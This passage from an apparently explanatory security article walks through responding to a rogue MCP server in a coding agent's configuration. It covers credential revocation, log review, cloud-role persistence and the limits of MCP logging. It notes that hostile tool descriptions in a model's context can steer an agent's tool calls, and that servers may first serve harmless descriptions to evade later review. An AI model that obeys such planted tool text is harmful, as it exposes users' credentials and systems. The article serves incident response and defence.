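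OX Security's rule covers more secrets than Socket's, and "reachable" can include secrets that were never on the machine. SafeDep's *Malicious durabletask on PyPI* describes a stealer with a component built to collect secrets from AWS Secrets Manager, a cloud service that stores passwords and keys. If the infected machine had permission to read that store, the secrets in it are exposed too.

The order of steps in a short action list can be misleading. StepSecurity's list for mrmustard mentions replacing credentials before removing the package and its hooks. Someone who followed that order on the infected machine could expose the new credentials to the malware.

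### A worked response

Suppose a developer finds a rogue MCP server in their coding agent's configuration, and nobody knows how it got there. Their laptop holds one GitHub token and can use one cloud role, a set of permissions that the cloud platform grants through temporary credentials.

The developer disconnects the laptop from the network, leaves it on and doesn't reopen the agent. An investigator copies the configuration entry, the server's files, the agent's conversation history and the installation logs. The date on the configuration file is a useful clue, but a later edit may have changed it, so the review of account logs should start well before that date. Infinum planned to review its cloud logs from 29 April, twelve days before the TanStack releases.

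A colleague checks whether other machines have the same server. Once those machines are offline too, the colleague uses a clean machine to revoke the GitHub token. Changing the developer's password may not cancel temporary credentials already issued for the cloud role, but an administrator can usually block their use by removing the role's permissions while the investigation continues.

The investigators then check what the attacker could have changed or used:

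| What to check | Signs of misuse | Records to use | What they may miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laptop and projects | Server entries, hooks, scheduled jobs or startup files that the developer didn't add | Copied files, project history and installation logs | Files that the malware deleted |
| GitHub account | New tokens, SSH keys, public repositories, workflows or code changes | Account and organisation audit logs, repository history | Copying of private code, depending on the plan and how long GitHub keeps the records |
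| Published packages | Releases that no maintainer made | Registry history, compared with the maintainers' own records | Hostile code that entered through an approved source change |
| Cloud role | Unfamiliar addresses, new users, roles or keys, and access to stored secrets | The cloud platform's audit log | Reads of individual files, if nobody had turned on that logging |
| Services whose keys were exposed | Unexpected logins or charges | Each service's access log and billing records | Actions that look like the owner's normal use |

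An attacker may have used the GitHub token to steal more secrets. The May malware added workflows that sent a repository's CI secrets to an outside server, according to The Hacker News. If the developer's token could change workflows in a repository, the colleague has to check that repository and replace its secrets too. The colleague should also look for new public repositories in the developer's account, because Mini Shai-Hulud sometimes published stolen data there, where other attackers could find it.

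The administrator needs to look for any new access the attacker created with the cloud role. UNC6426 had created a second role, for example, so disabling the first would not have been enough. The same problem can arise with model providers. A director at Unit 42 told Business Standard that developer accounts may have high spending limits and permission to create more API keys. Unit 42 found companies that had lost millions of dollars to stolen AI credentials before discovering the misuse.

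The investigators then review which workflows can get credentials for the cloud role. If the role trusts a repository that the attacker could change, a malicious workflow may get new credentials even after the colleague revokes the old token. The investigators should remove that trust until they have checked the repository.

Finally, they check for later activity under the same identities, even if the first search finds nothing. When the account from the durabletask attack reappeared in June, StepSecurity found a malicious program in a repository and four configuration files that pointed to it. One of those files ran the program when someone opened the folder in VS Code.

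### What MCP does not record

The investigators may never find out what the rogue server did on the laptop. MCP defines the messages between clients and servers but doesn't create an audit log. The specification recommends, but doesn't require, that clients log tool use, so the available records depend on the host application.

Even a complete record of MCP messages would leave out much of the attack. A local server can open files and contact other machines without sending an MCP message. The command in its configuration entry also runs before the client and server exchange any messages. To see those actions, investigators need records from the operating system or the network, and many laptops don't keep them in enough detail.

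A list of tool calls doesn't explain why the model made them. To explain them, the host would also have to store the tool descriptions and outputs that were in the model's context at the time. Requesting the descriptions from the server afterward may return different text, because a server can send harmless descriptions to each new client at first, as happened in the August 2026 campaign.

Package registry records have a similar gap. StepSecurity, which sells monitoring software, notes that registry gateways cover only the traffic that clients send through them. A server that malware writes directly to the laptop, as SANDWORM_MODE did, leaves no download record of its own. If the records don't show whether the server read a particular key, the company has to assume that it did and replace the key.
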